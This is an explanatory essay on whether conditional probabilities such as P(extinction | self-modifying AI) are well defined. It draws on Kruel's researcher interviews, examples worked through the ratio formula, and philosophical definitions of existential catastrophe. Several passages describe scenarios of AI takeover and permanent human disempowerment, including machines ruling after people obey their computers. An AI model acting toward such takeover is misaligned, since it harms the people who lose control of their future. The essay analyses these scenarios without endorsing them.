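# Whether conditional probabilities like P(extinction | self-modifying AI) are well defined

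## What does P(extinction | self-modifying AI) ask?

P(extinction | self-modifying AI) is the probability that humanity dies out, given that somebody creates an artificial intelligence able to change its own code, training or design. It is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one event supposing that another happens. AI researchers have given estimates of it ranging from zero to 95%. Others have declined to give one because they thought the question was badly posed or saw no way to arrive at a number.

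Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, AI, collected many of those answers. Between 2011 and 2013 he emailed researchers questions about the risks of AI and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) gathers the posts and reproduces his letter, which explained that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic tie, and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog".

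Kruel told his readers that he had no sampling plan. He wrote to people with many citations or a good reputation, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for technical keywords, and anyone his readers suggested. His list of interviews has thirty-six people, most of whom worked on AI or close to it, though it also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, was the first person Kruel wrote to and never replied. An average of the answers from this sample would be weak evidence of what AI researchers believed at the time. The replies are more useful as a record of how informed people respond when asked to put a number on a conditional probability.

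### The wording and the answers

Kruel changed the question over time. He first asked for the probability of "human extinction as a result of badly done AI". In a remark underneath, he restated this as P(human extinction | badly done AI) and explained "badly done" as "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad competence rather than skill at one task.) Even then, the wording varied between letters. He asked Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, for the chance of "us being wiped out by badly done AI". He asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about "negative" consequences and noted that "negative" meant human extinction.

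The later version dropped the phrase "badly done". Kruel now asked about "human extinction within 100 years as a result of AI capable of self-modification", and added in brackets that he meant AI "not provably non-dangerous, if that is even possible". He also changed the formula, which now stood for the probability of human extinction by AI, given that an AI of this kind "is created". He added the 100-year limit to the sentence only after one respondent, Kevin Korb, complained that the question had no time frame, and he left it out of the formula.

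Some of the people who replied gave figures:

| Respondent | Form of the question | Answer | Period the respondent named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monica Anderson, founder of an AI company | later | 0.00% | none |
| Nils Nilsson, one of the first AI researchers | early | 0.01% | the current century |
| Peter Gacs, computer scientist | later | near 1% | none |
| Shane Legg | early, "negative consequences" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | within a year of roughly human-level AI |
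| Donald Loveland, specialist in automated theorem proving | early | 95% | "ultimately" |

Loveland's figure is 9,500 times Nilsson's, but the two men may hardly have disagreed about AI. Nilsson confined his answer to this century and wrote of the time after it, "who knows?" Loveland expected artificial life to succeed humans in the long run, but said elsewhere in the same interview that he felt people were safe from an AI takeover this century. At the other end of the table, one LessWrong reader took Anderson's two decimals as a sign of rounding. If she did round, her answer covers anything below 0.005% and could be as much as half of Nilsson's.

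Many respondents gave no figure. Franklin called the probability "tiny" and asked Kruel to warn readers that his responses were "strictly half-baked". Hector Levesque, who works on knowledge representation, wrote "Low". Korb thought the question was poorly phrased, and Richard Loosemore, who works on AGI, rejected its premises. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist, was certain that humans would lose their dominance but thought their survival would depend on whether their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

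### What the notation means

In probability theory an event is a set of possibilities, and the event happens if the actual course of the world is one of them. Let A be the condition, that somebody creates the self-modifying AI, and let E be the outcome, that humans go extinct. P is a function that assigns every event a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Kruel asked what probability "do you assign", so in his question P stands for the respondent's credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number, though probability has other interpretations. The vertical bar stands for "given". For a condition whose probability is above zero, the ratio formula fixes the value:

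P(E | A) = P(E and A) / P(A)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone imagines 1,000 possible futures and considers them equally likely. In 400 of them somebody creates the AI, and 40 of those 400 end in human extinction. To find the probability of extinction given the AI, they ignore the 600 futures without the AI and divide 40 by 400, which gives 10%. The formula gives the same result: P(E and A) / P(A) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10.

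The discarded futures don't affect the answer. If only 10 of the 1,000 futures contained the AI and 1 of those 10 ended in extinction, P(E | A) would still be 10%. Two people can therefore disagree about whether anyone will ever build such a machine and still give the same conditional probability. But if someone gives the condition a probability of exactly zero, the conditional probability is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Loosemore came close to this position, because he held that nobody could build an AI of the kind described that was also intelligent enough to be dangerous.

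Now suppose that 20 of the 600 futures without the AI also end in extinction, from war or disease or an asteroid. The same imagined futures then yield four different numbers, and in conversation any of them might pass for "the probability of extinction from AI":

- P(E | A), extinction given the AI, is 40 out of 400, or 10%.
- P(E and A), a future with both the AI and extinction, is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.
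- P(E), extinction with or without the AI, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.
- P(A | E), the AI given extinction, is 40 out of 60, or about 67%.

Kruel's change from "human extinction" to "human extinction by AI" also changes the count. If a natural plague causes 5 of the 40 extinctions in futures that contain the AI, the early formula includes those 5 and the later one excludes them, which leaves 35 out of 400, or 8.75%.

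People easily confuse these quantities, and Kruel's respondents did too. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, answered that disaster seemed more likely to come from nuclear or biological weapons, or from some natural event. This comparison bears on P(A | E), which concerns the probable cause of an extinction if one occurs, but it barely constrains P(E | A). Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 futures contain the AI, that 9 of those 10 end in extinction, and that 91 other futures end in extinction for other reasons. The AI is then present in just 9% of the extinctions, so Plaisted's comparison holds, but P(E | A) is 90%.

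Nilsson's 0.01% is ambiguous in another way. He may have meant the chance of extinction given the AI, or the chance that both the AI and extinction occur this century. The difference is small in his case. He gave a 90% chance that by 2100 machines would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. If that can stand in for the condition, a joint probability of 0.01% implies a conditional probability of about 0.011%. But suppose someone else also answered 0.01% and gave the AI only a 1% chance of existing this century (again an invented figure). If that person's answer was a joint probability, it implies a conditional probability of 1%, a hundred times higher.

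### Why the question came back in September 2026

These ambiguities reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The press called such figures p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Hubinger's figure specifies an outcome and a date but no condition, so it cannot be compared with an answer to Kruel without knowing how likely Hubinger thinks the AI is. For example, if he gave the AI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade (an invented figure) and attributed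 the whole 10% to it, his P(E | A) would be 20%. Other figures specified less. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed the 10% to 20% that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives for human extinction next to the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives for things going "really, really badly". Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

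### Well defined and well grounded

Critics of these numbers tend to combine two complaints, one about how the question is defined and one about the evidence for an answer. On the first, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalled that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, wants every forecast tied to an objective measure and a deadline. On the second, he quoted Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton's remark would stand even if everybody agreed on exactly what they were estimating.

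A conditional probability is well defined if the events are specific, "given" has one meaning, and a probability function then gives exactly one value. It is well grounded if the evidence confines reasonable people to a narrow range of values. The chance that a fair die shows a 2, given that it shows an even number, is both well defined and well grounded, because anyone who accepts that the die is fair can only reasonably put it at one third. But however carefully "life" and "liquid water" are defined, two competent astronomers might still disagree about the chance that a particular distant planet has life, given that it has liquid water, with one putting it at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

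Legg ran into both difficulties when he replied to Kruel. He first objected that the answer "depends a lot on how you define things", because extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. He then chose the shorter period himself, which made the question more precise, but his estimate was still "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

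People can disagree about the answer to a well-defined question, because the definition requires one value for each probability function and different people have different credences. Gacs at 1% and Legg at 50% could each have had a definite event in mind. Agreement does not show that a question is well defined either, since two people who both say 10% may be talking about different outcomes over different periods. They may also have arrived at the number in different ways. Inside an AI laboratory, as Axios noted, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. An insurer can calculate the same figure from thousands of past claims.

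From these definitions come four tests for any proposed P(E | A):

1. Are the events specific? Someone with a complete record of history should be able to say whether A happened and whether E happened. If two careful readers of that record could still disagree about whether a machine had been "self-modifying", there is no settled set of futures to count.
2. Does the mathematics give one value? With P(A) above zero the ratio formula does. At zero it gives none, and any value has to come from somewhere else.
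3. Does "given" have one reading? A person may learn that a laboratory has built the AI, or may be deciding whether to build it, and the probability of extinction need not be the same in the two cases.
4. Does the evidence narrow the value? This is the test of whether the number is well grounded, and a question can pass the other three and fail it badly.

Defining the event before estimating its probability matters to some extent, because evidence cannot narrow the probability of an undefined event. Korb followed this order. He first objected to the missing time frame and to the word "provably", then said that people had every prospect of building an AI that behaves reasonably towards humans, if they could build one at all.

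## What counts as self-modifying AI, and by when?

Korb's two complaints are about the question's missing time frame and the word "provably". The missing time frame affects the outcome, because extinction this century and extinction at some point are different events. "Provably" is part of the condition, along with "capable of self-modification" and "is created".

### The time limit

Korb told Kruel to ask about a definite period because "the probability of human extinction sometime or other is 1". If he is right, then without a deadline, P(extinction | A) is 1 for any condition A with nonzero probability, even a harmless one such as rain next Tuesday.

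The argument doesn't quite fit Kruel's question, which was about extinction as a result of AI. That isn't certain even over unlimited time, because something else may kill everyone first. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and all other dangers combined have the same chance (these figures are invented, like all those in the examples below). Humanity then certainly dies out eventually, but AI is the cause only about half the time. The answer would still be about 50% if both dangers were a hundred times smaller. Korb was therefore right to want a time frame, because an answer without one gives almost no information about how much danger anyone faces.

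The effect of a deadline is easy to calculate if the yearly risk is constant. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.905, and the chance of extinction within the century is the remaining 9.5%. In general, for a yearly risk r and a period of n years:

P(extinction within n years) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

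The risk might instead be greatest just after somebody builds the AI and then fall as people learn to manage it. The table compares the constant risk with one that starts at 5% in the first year and halves every year after that.

| Years after the AI is built | Constant risk of 0.1% a year | 5% in the first year, halving yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.7% |
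| 1,000 | 63% | 9.7% |

Two people with these beliefs would give Kruel nearly the same answer for 100 years, but their answers for one year, the period Legg chose, would differ by a factor of 50.

Other respondents picked their own periods too. John Tromp, a computer scientist, would not make projections beyond his lifetime, which he took to be about 40 years. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber, who designs self-improving programs, answered a question that gave no date with "Low for the next few months". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses a much longer period in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, where he argues that safety would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for "a hundred years or more". An argument like this depends heavily on the length of the period, because even a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal error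 each year leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century.

Kruel did not say whether his 100-year limit runs from the date of his email or from the creation of the AI. Korb gave a 50% chance that AI would match humans at science and engineering by 2200. If that date can stand in for self-modifying AI and the 100 years began with the email, then in a large share of the futures where somebody eventually builds the AI, they do so after the limit has passed. Korb's answer would then have to be well below 100%, even if he thought the AI would kill everyone on its first day.

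### "Not provably non-dangerous"

Korb's second objection was that "Outside of mathematics, little is provable." Several other respondents agreed. Leo Pape, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, said that nobody can prove anything about how even simple machines operate, and that air travel would be a lot safer if they could. Pei Wang, who works on AGI, asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove an aeroplane safe before building it. If these three are right, every AI that anyone could build is "not provably non-dangerous", so deleting the phrase would not change the condition.

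Loosemore believed nearly the opposite, that proving an AI friendly was essential and "not a difficult task at all" with the right kind of design. He also held that the wrong kind could never be dangerous, so on his view the phrase rules out every AI worth worrying about. Whether the phrase excludes nothing or almost everything therefore depends on an engineering dispute, which respondents have to settle before they can estimate any risk.

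It also matters what the proof shows. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful for the goal its user gave it. Such a proof offers no protection if the goal is harmful. Schmidhuber expected that once somebody published a practical recipe, many users would give their machines goals that conflict with those of other people. The condition would then be true even if one machine had a safety proof, since Kruel's wording requires only that somebody creates one AI without such a proof.

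Laurent Orseau, another AGI researcher, suggested replacing "provably friendly" with "provably epsilon-friendly", meaning that the chance of the AI turning unfriendly is provably below some tiny number. This is closer to how engineers treat failure rates, though he wasn't sure that anyone could achieve it. He also pointed out that the risk depends on whether people leave safety aside or do serious research on it first. Kruel's condition covers both cases, so the answer is a weighted average:

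P(E | A) = P(E | A, careful) × P(careful | A) + P(E | A, careless) × P(careless | A)

Suppose everyone agrees that a careless project has a 20% chance of ending in extinction and a careful one 1%. Someone who expects half of the possible projects to be careless should put P(extinction | self-modifying AI) at 10.5%, and someone who expects one in ten should put it at 2.9%. Both answers are well defined, but they differ because the two people disagree about the builders. An observer who saw only the numbers could easily mistake this for a disagreement about the technology.

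The earlier phrase, "badly done AI", had a different fault. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student working on AI, complained that it "pushes around the probability", because an AI that did no harm would not count as badly done. Of the 1,000 imagined futures, 400 contain the AI and 40 of those end in extinction, so the chance of extinction given the AI is 10%. If the AI does serious harm in only 80 of the 400, including all 40 that end in extinction, the chance given a harmful AI is 50%. Kruel's definition of "badly done" did not mention harm, so respondents who followed it would have answered a different question from those who followed the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman, who studies how machines learn from reward, carefully restated the question as the probability of extinction caused by badly done AI, given badly done AI. He answered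 "epsilon", or practically zero, but his version still used "badly done AI" in both the event and the condition.

### "Capable of self-modification" and "created"

Demski and Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered the same question at about the same time but disagreed about whether self-modifying AI already existed. Demski wrote that people had arguably already created AIs matching Kruel's description, "with few negative consequences", and he assumed that Kruel also meant AI of roughly human level. Hayes told Kruel that self-modification "in any useful sense has never been technically demonstrated". He granted that machines learn, but said that learning makes them, like people, better informed and no more intelligent.

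Kruel could have avoided some of this ambiguity by repeating his own wording. In the final set of questions that Gyrodiot reproduces, the question about safety research describes an AI good enough at science, mathematics, engineering and programming "to be capable of radical self-modification". The next question, about extinction, has only the phrase "AI capable of self-modification". A respondent might have assumed that both questions meant the same kind of AI, or might have taken the shorter phrase literally.

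In the LessWrong comments on Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, one reader proposed "human-level competence at improving its source code" as the threshold for his questions about human-level AI. Another asked which human this meant, since an average person, an average professional programmer and the best programmer alive would set very different standards.

"Created" has a similar problem, because a technology can take decades to arrive. Michael Dyer guessed roughly when human-level AI might arrive but would not give percentages, because a breakthrough can come long before the technology is commonplace. He noted that several decades separated the first mobile phone from the billions in use. Demski noted that a human-level system might need 20 years of training to reach adult ability, so its builders could fairly date its creation to the start or the end of that period. A researcher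 whom Kruel quoted anonymously doubted that the arrival of human-level AI would be a single identifiable event.

### Is the condition already true?

By October 2026 the evidence supports Demski on the weaker readings. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write software) that edits its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's design, but instead of relying on proofs, it produces altered versions of itself, tests them on programming problems and builds on the ones that work. Over many rounds this raised its score on one benchmark from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so Hayes could reply that the agent had acquired better tools but was no more intelligent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) went a little further. It uses the company's Gemini models to search for better programs,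 and one it found shortened the training of Gemini itself by 1%.

AI companies also report that their models do much of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution about its exact value. OpenAI (2026) claimed in *Research acceleration* to have a system that can carry out research tasks lasting a few days, although people still direct it and decide what to study.

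Whether any of this is *self*-modification depends on what counts as the same AI. When Claude writes code for a later Claude, it changes its successor, not itself. But Dyer was worried about this kind of process when he described robots that "design new versions of themselves", and a definition that excluded it would miss much of what people fear.

| Reading of the condition | True by October 2026? |
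|---|---|
| An AI rewrites part of its own code and performs better | Yes, in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| An AI does much of the work on its successor, with people in charge | Yes, if Anthropic's figures are right |
| An AI designs and trains its successor without people | Neither company claims this; OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028 |
| An AI can rewrite all of itself once it has proved the change useful | Only as a theoretical design |

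A reading that is already true makes the condition idle. If a person is certain that A is true, then P(A) = 1, and P(E and A) is the same as P(E), because no future without A remains. The ratio formula becomes:

P(E | A) = P(E) / 1 = P(E)

Of the 1,000 imagined futures, 60 end in extinction from any cause. On the weakest reading, all 1,000 contain self-modifying AI, since it exists now, so P(extinction | self-modifying AI) is just the overall 6% chance of extinction, including from war, disease and asteroids. The later formula, which covers only extinction by AI, would exclude those other causes, but the condition would still not change the probability. On Demski's literal reading, the condition was already met when Kruel sent his emails.

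### What vagueness does to the number

A vague term has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Someone could know every line of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and still not know whether to call it "capable of self-modification". The phrase therefore describes a family of events, one for each reasonable place to draw the line, and each has its own conditional probability of extinction.

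Suppose the weakest reading of "self-modifying AI" covers all 1,000 of the same futures, and a middle reading covers the 400 used before. A strong reading, on which the AI redesigns itself without human help, covers only 50 futures, and 20 of those end in extinction. The probability of extinction is then 6% on the weakest reading, 10% on the middle one and 40% on the strong one. A person can accept all three figures without contradiction. Two people who agree about all 1,000 futures can still argue over whether the risk is 6% or 40%, because they are using different readings.

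Averaging over the readings mixes uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about the question. With equal weights the average is about 19%, which isn't the probability of extinction under any of the readings. It would also change if Kruel explained what he meant, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

A vague definition does little harm if every reasonable reading of it gives a similar probability, say between 9% and 11%. Hayes, who answered "Zero" and called the whole idea ludicrous, would presumably have given the same answer under a wide range of definitions. Vagueness matters most for people who think, as Demski did, that the danger depends heavily on how capable the AI is, because their answer changes with how capable an AI must be to count as self-modifying.

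### Tightening the question

A forecaster can fix Kruel's wording by choosing a threshold, naming a judge and setting a closing date, so that it describes one event instead of many. This is a good reply to the claim that such probabilities can never be well defined. Nilsson did something similar on his own initiative when he replaced "human-level machine intelligence" with his test of 80% of human jobs.

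Readers of his interview soon found gaps in the new definition. One pointed out that if holding a door open counts as a job, existing computers might pass "without being turned on". Another asked whether a job that only one person in the world does, such as flossing horses' teeth, should count as much as one that employs millions. Weighting jobs by the number of people who do them solves this, but the weights shift as machines take over the work. A forecaster could make the definition precise by fixing the list of jobs and their weights on a particular day, but this would involve some arbitrary choices that have little to do with extinction.

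In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio suggests a different remedy, which is to ask about better-defined events whose sequence could lead to catastrophe instead of trying to predict catastrophe directly. Each question is then easier to judge, but forecasters have to specify how the events depend on each other before they can draw any conclusions about the catastrophe from the answers.

Old estimates also can't simply be reused for a more precise question. Nobody knows what probability Gacs, who said 1%, would have given if asked about an AI that trains its successor without human help. More precision can exclude cases that people were worried about. Legg thought the human team behind a human-level AI was more likely than the AI itself to make it far more capable, with self-improvement coming afterwards. If the condition required the AI to redesign itself without help, it would not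 cover a disaster that happened while people were still doing the work.

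## Is human extinction the right outcome to ask about?

Extinction looks easier to define than self-modifying AI, since either some humans are alive or none are. But several of the people Kruel wrote to expected AI to end human control of the world without killing everyone, and we can infer almost nothing about how likely they thought that was from a probability of extinction.

Dyer put the probability that humans will lose their dominance at 100%. He reasoned that biological creatures suit only the planets they evolved on, so any civilisation that avoids destroying itself will eventually build artificial minds to travel through space. He thought that if a flying saucer ever landed, there was a 99.99% chance that a synthetic being would step out. He gave no figure for human extinction. He thought the machines would decide that, and that they might even take human life to new planets, where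 it would thrive.

Gacs put extinction near 1%, but he didn't expect humans to stay in charge. He thought people were handing decisions to machines day by day, often to gain an advantage over competitors, and he illustrated this with a story he had made up almost forty years earlier. World War III breaks out, and the American and Soviet governments ask their computers what to do. The American computer recommends dropping the first bomb on the Pentagon, and the Soviet one recommends the Kremlin. The Americans ignore the advice, the Soviets obey and win, and machines rule from then on. Gacs's estimate was low partly because he thought humans might become irrelevant, which would leave machines with no pressing reason to eradicate them.

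Loveland's 95%, the highest figure Kruel received, is misleading in the opposite direction. It covers humans gradually evolving into artificial life as well as being replaced by it, and Loveland wanted this to happen. Later in the interview, he said he hoped humanity would last long enough to "evolve into, or be taken over by, another type of intelligence".

In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous computer scientist on the alignment team of a major AI laboratory (the team that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment. These add up to 110%, so some futures must count as both. If every extinction counts as disempowerment, the chance of disempowerment without extinction is 60%. If the overlap is as small as possible,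 10%, that chance is 75%. The extinction figure alone would not have shown that this researcher considers disempowerment without extinction the most likely outcome.

### Five different outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction in the strict biological sense, meaning that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, and points out that this is a demanding standard. A disaster that kills billions of people does not meet it, and neither does one that leaves the survivors unable to have children, until the last of them dies. Forecasters sometimes prefer a population threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, treated a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

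Replacement means that biological humans give way to artificial or altered successors, violently or gradually. Disempowerment means that humans survive, perhaps in great comfort, but permanently lose control over their future. The two figures from the researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed add up to more than 100%, so the researcher must have counted at least some extinctions as disempowerment. An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The table applies these terms to four imagined futures.

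| Future | No humans alive | Fewer than 5,000 humans | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and then breaks down | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A disaster leaves 3,000 people, whose descendants rebuild civilisation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Machines look after eight billion people, who can never take back control | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
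| People choose to have artificial children until no biological humans remain | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |

The choice between zero and 5,000 probably makes little difference to an estimate, because it matters only if a disaster kills almost all of eight billion people but leaves a few thousand alive. Whether to include replacement and disempowerment matters far more. Someone who expects the third future and someone who expects the fourth could agree that humans will lose their place to machines, yet one would give Kruel a number near 0% and the other a number near 100%.

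### Would altered descendants be human?

A species can disappear without any unusual number of deaths. If a population changes gradually over many generations, biologists may classify its later members as a new species, and the old species then no longer exists even though its line of descent never broke. This is called pseudoextinction. No parent in such a lineage has a child of a different species, and biologists partly choose where one species ends and the next begins.

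If *Homo sapiens* ended by evolving into a distinct species, few people would consider it a disaster. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that such continued evolution would not in itself be "cause for concern". Natural evolution is also too slow to affect an estimate for the next 100 years, although it could affect one like Loveland's, which covers what happens "ultimately".

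Technology could change people much faster. Loosemore told Kruel that some people would choose to raise their own intelligence to the level of the machines, which would blur any comparison between humans and AI. A more extreme possibility is uploading, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a person's brain. Suppose everyone alive uploaded themselves and their bodies then died. By the biological definition humanity would be extinct, even if the uploads said they were the same people. Whether they were right would depend on whether the copies were conscious and on what makes someone the same person over time. Forecasters can't settle either question with population figures.

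Eray Ozkural, another computer scientist who answered Kruel, thought that a superior AI might decide to "scan and archive our species for using later" instead of extinguishing humans. There might then be no living humans for a time, but the AI could bring humans back from the archive. A forecaster would have to say whether extinction must be permanent, and whether a stored copy is enough to prevent it.

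Sienicki and Sienicki count only living members of *Homo sapiens*, which clearly excludes uploads but is less clear about people with heavily altered genes. They add that anyone who wants to count successors as a continuation of humanity would need to define continuity. Kruel could have given either definition in a sentence, but his respondents still could not have told from it whether the outcome was bad.

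### Would replacement be a catastrophe?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the best-known definitions of existential risk. His 2002 version, quoted in Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves notes that Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something close to Bostrom's broader "Earth-originating intelligent life". On either definition, human extinction is not automatically an existential catastrophe, because intelligent machines built by humans would also be Earth-originating intelligent life.

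Greaves explains why a definition might allow this. She argues that humans are special among the species on Earth because of their intelligence and their high degree of sentience, or capacity for well-being. If another kind of being with both properties took over, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Her best definition based on extinction is therefore the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She includes "premature" because all life must die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support it. Korb had raised a similar point with Kruel about the missing time frame.

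In later work, Torres distinguished terminal extinction, in which the human species disappears permanently, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. This debate often conflates the two. Someone could consider final extinction a terrible loss but be content with terminal extinction if the right successors took over.

Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, arguing that humans should bring about their own extinction once they can build artificial creatures with significantly better lives. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant property of natural ones, including consciousness, and that leaving out human failings such as cruelty and physical decline will be fairly easy.

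Shiller starts from a principle that many people accept, that it is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also changes which people will be born. He sees no good way to accept this while denying that we should make future generations much better off when it takes only a small sacrifice from us. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and on his assumptions artificial creatures could get more well-being out of them than humans can. He concludes that our children should be artificial.

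He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't say that anyone should be barred from having biological children, only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He answers the objection that imperfections give human life its depth by saying that designers could make the artificial creatures imperfect too.

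Shiller's assumption that machines could be conscious is a weaker point. He calls it perhaps the most controversial of his assumptions and says he cannot properly defend it in the article. If it is false, his proposal would replace people who can enjoy their lives with machines that can't enjoy anything. The machines might still act as if they were happy, so even someone with a complete record of their behaviour might not be able to tell whether the replacement had been very good or disastrous.

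Shiller's argument also depends on replacement doing little harm to the people alive at the time. For someone who cares deeply that humans continue to exist, their disappearance is itself a great loss. Shiller finds this attachment understandable but sees no weighty justification for it. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This might make the loss smaller than it seems, but it would do little to reassure someone who is attached to the human species itself.

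None of this makes a violent takeover acceptable. But Kruel's question about extinction covers both a violent takeover and the peaceful transition that Shiller recommends, so someone who gives a high probability might fear the outcome or hope for it.

### How much has to be lost?

Existential catastrophe also includes disasters that people survive, so a forecaster has to say how much humanity must lose for a disaster to count. Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, which could be measured by the best future still possible. Greaves rejects this measure with the example of a totalitarian government that takes over the world and has only about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so by this measure humanity has lost no potential, yet most people would call the takeover a catastrophe.

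She prefers a definition based on expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had also proposed in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that expected value.

Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and both extinction and permanent dictatorship are worth 0 (invented values). If humanity's chance of flourishing is 60% before the takeover and 1% after it, the expected value of the future falls from 60 to 1, a loss of more than 98%, even though the best possible future is still worth 100.

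This handles the example well, but it makes the outcome harder to use in a conditional probability. Suppose rebels overthrow the government after ten terrible years and humanity flourishes. By the expected-value definition, the takeover was still an existential catastrophe, even though a good future followed, because recovery was so unlikely at the time of the takeover. Greaves suggests calling the rescue an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

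A complete record of events would therefore not be enough to decide whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. Whoever is judging would also need a set of values, a probability for each possible future at the time of the takeover, and a threshold for "a large fraction". Greaves considers both 50% and 90% reasonable thresholds, and she accepts that the answer can vary with the evidence available to the person judging. This flexibility may be harmless for a philosopher comparing kinds of disaster, but a forecaster who asks for P(existential catastrophe | self-modifying AI) has to specify all of these before the question describes one event.

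The alternative is to count only value that humanity actually loses. This avoids putting probabilities inside the definition, but it makes a catastrophe hard to recognise when it happens. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, where only the inner circle knows it is permanent. Everyone else could reasonably keep hoping for recovery until the end of human history.

### The case for extinction

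Extinction is much easier to verify than permanent loss of control. Nobody would survive to confirm that extinction had happened, but a forecaster who is alive in 2100 can be certain that humanity did not die out before then. Nobody in 2100 could be as certain that humans had not permanently lost control, because a loss of control that looked temporary might last forever. It would be just as hard to confirm that the loss was permanent.

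Extinction also requires less agreement about values. Of the 400 imagined futures that contain the AI, 40 end in extinction. Suppose that in 10 of those 40, flourishing artificial successors take over peacefully, and that in 60 of the other 360, people live comfortably under permanent machine rule. Anyone who accepts these invented figures and defines humans biologically will put P(extinction | self-modifying AI) at 10%. Their probabilities of existential catastrophe can still be very different:

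- Someone who objects to both peaceful replacement and machine rule counts 100 catastrophes, or 25%.
- Someone who objects only to machine rule counts 90, or 22.5%.
- Someone who objects to neither counts 30, or 7.5%.

The probability of extinction can therefore be higher or lower than the probability of existential catastrophe. To convert one into the other, a reader needs to know whether the forecaster counts replacement by successors, or human survival under machine rule, as a catastrophe.

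People can agree on the probability of extinction while disagreeing about whether it would be bad. Greaves lists several views on which it would not be bad. Some people give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think animals would be better off without humans. To estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, people first have to settle which outcomes would be bad, because that determines which futures to count.

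Greaves is not convinced that a purely descriptive definition is better overall, since extinction leaves out too many of the disasters that concern people. This is a good reason to ask about more than extinction, but not to replace it with a single broader term, because a forecaster can ask about several specific outcomes and let readers decide which ones they consider catastrophic.

### Asking about several outcomes

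*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

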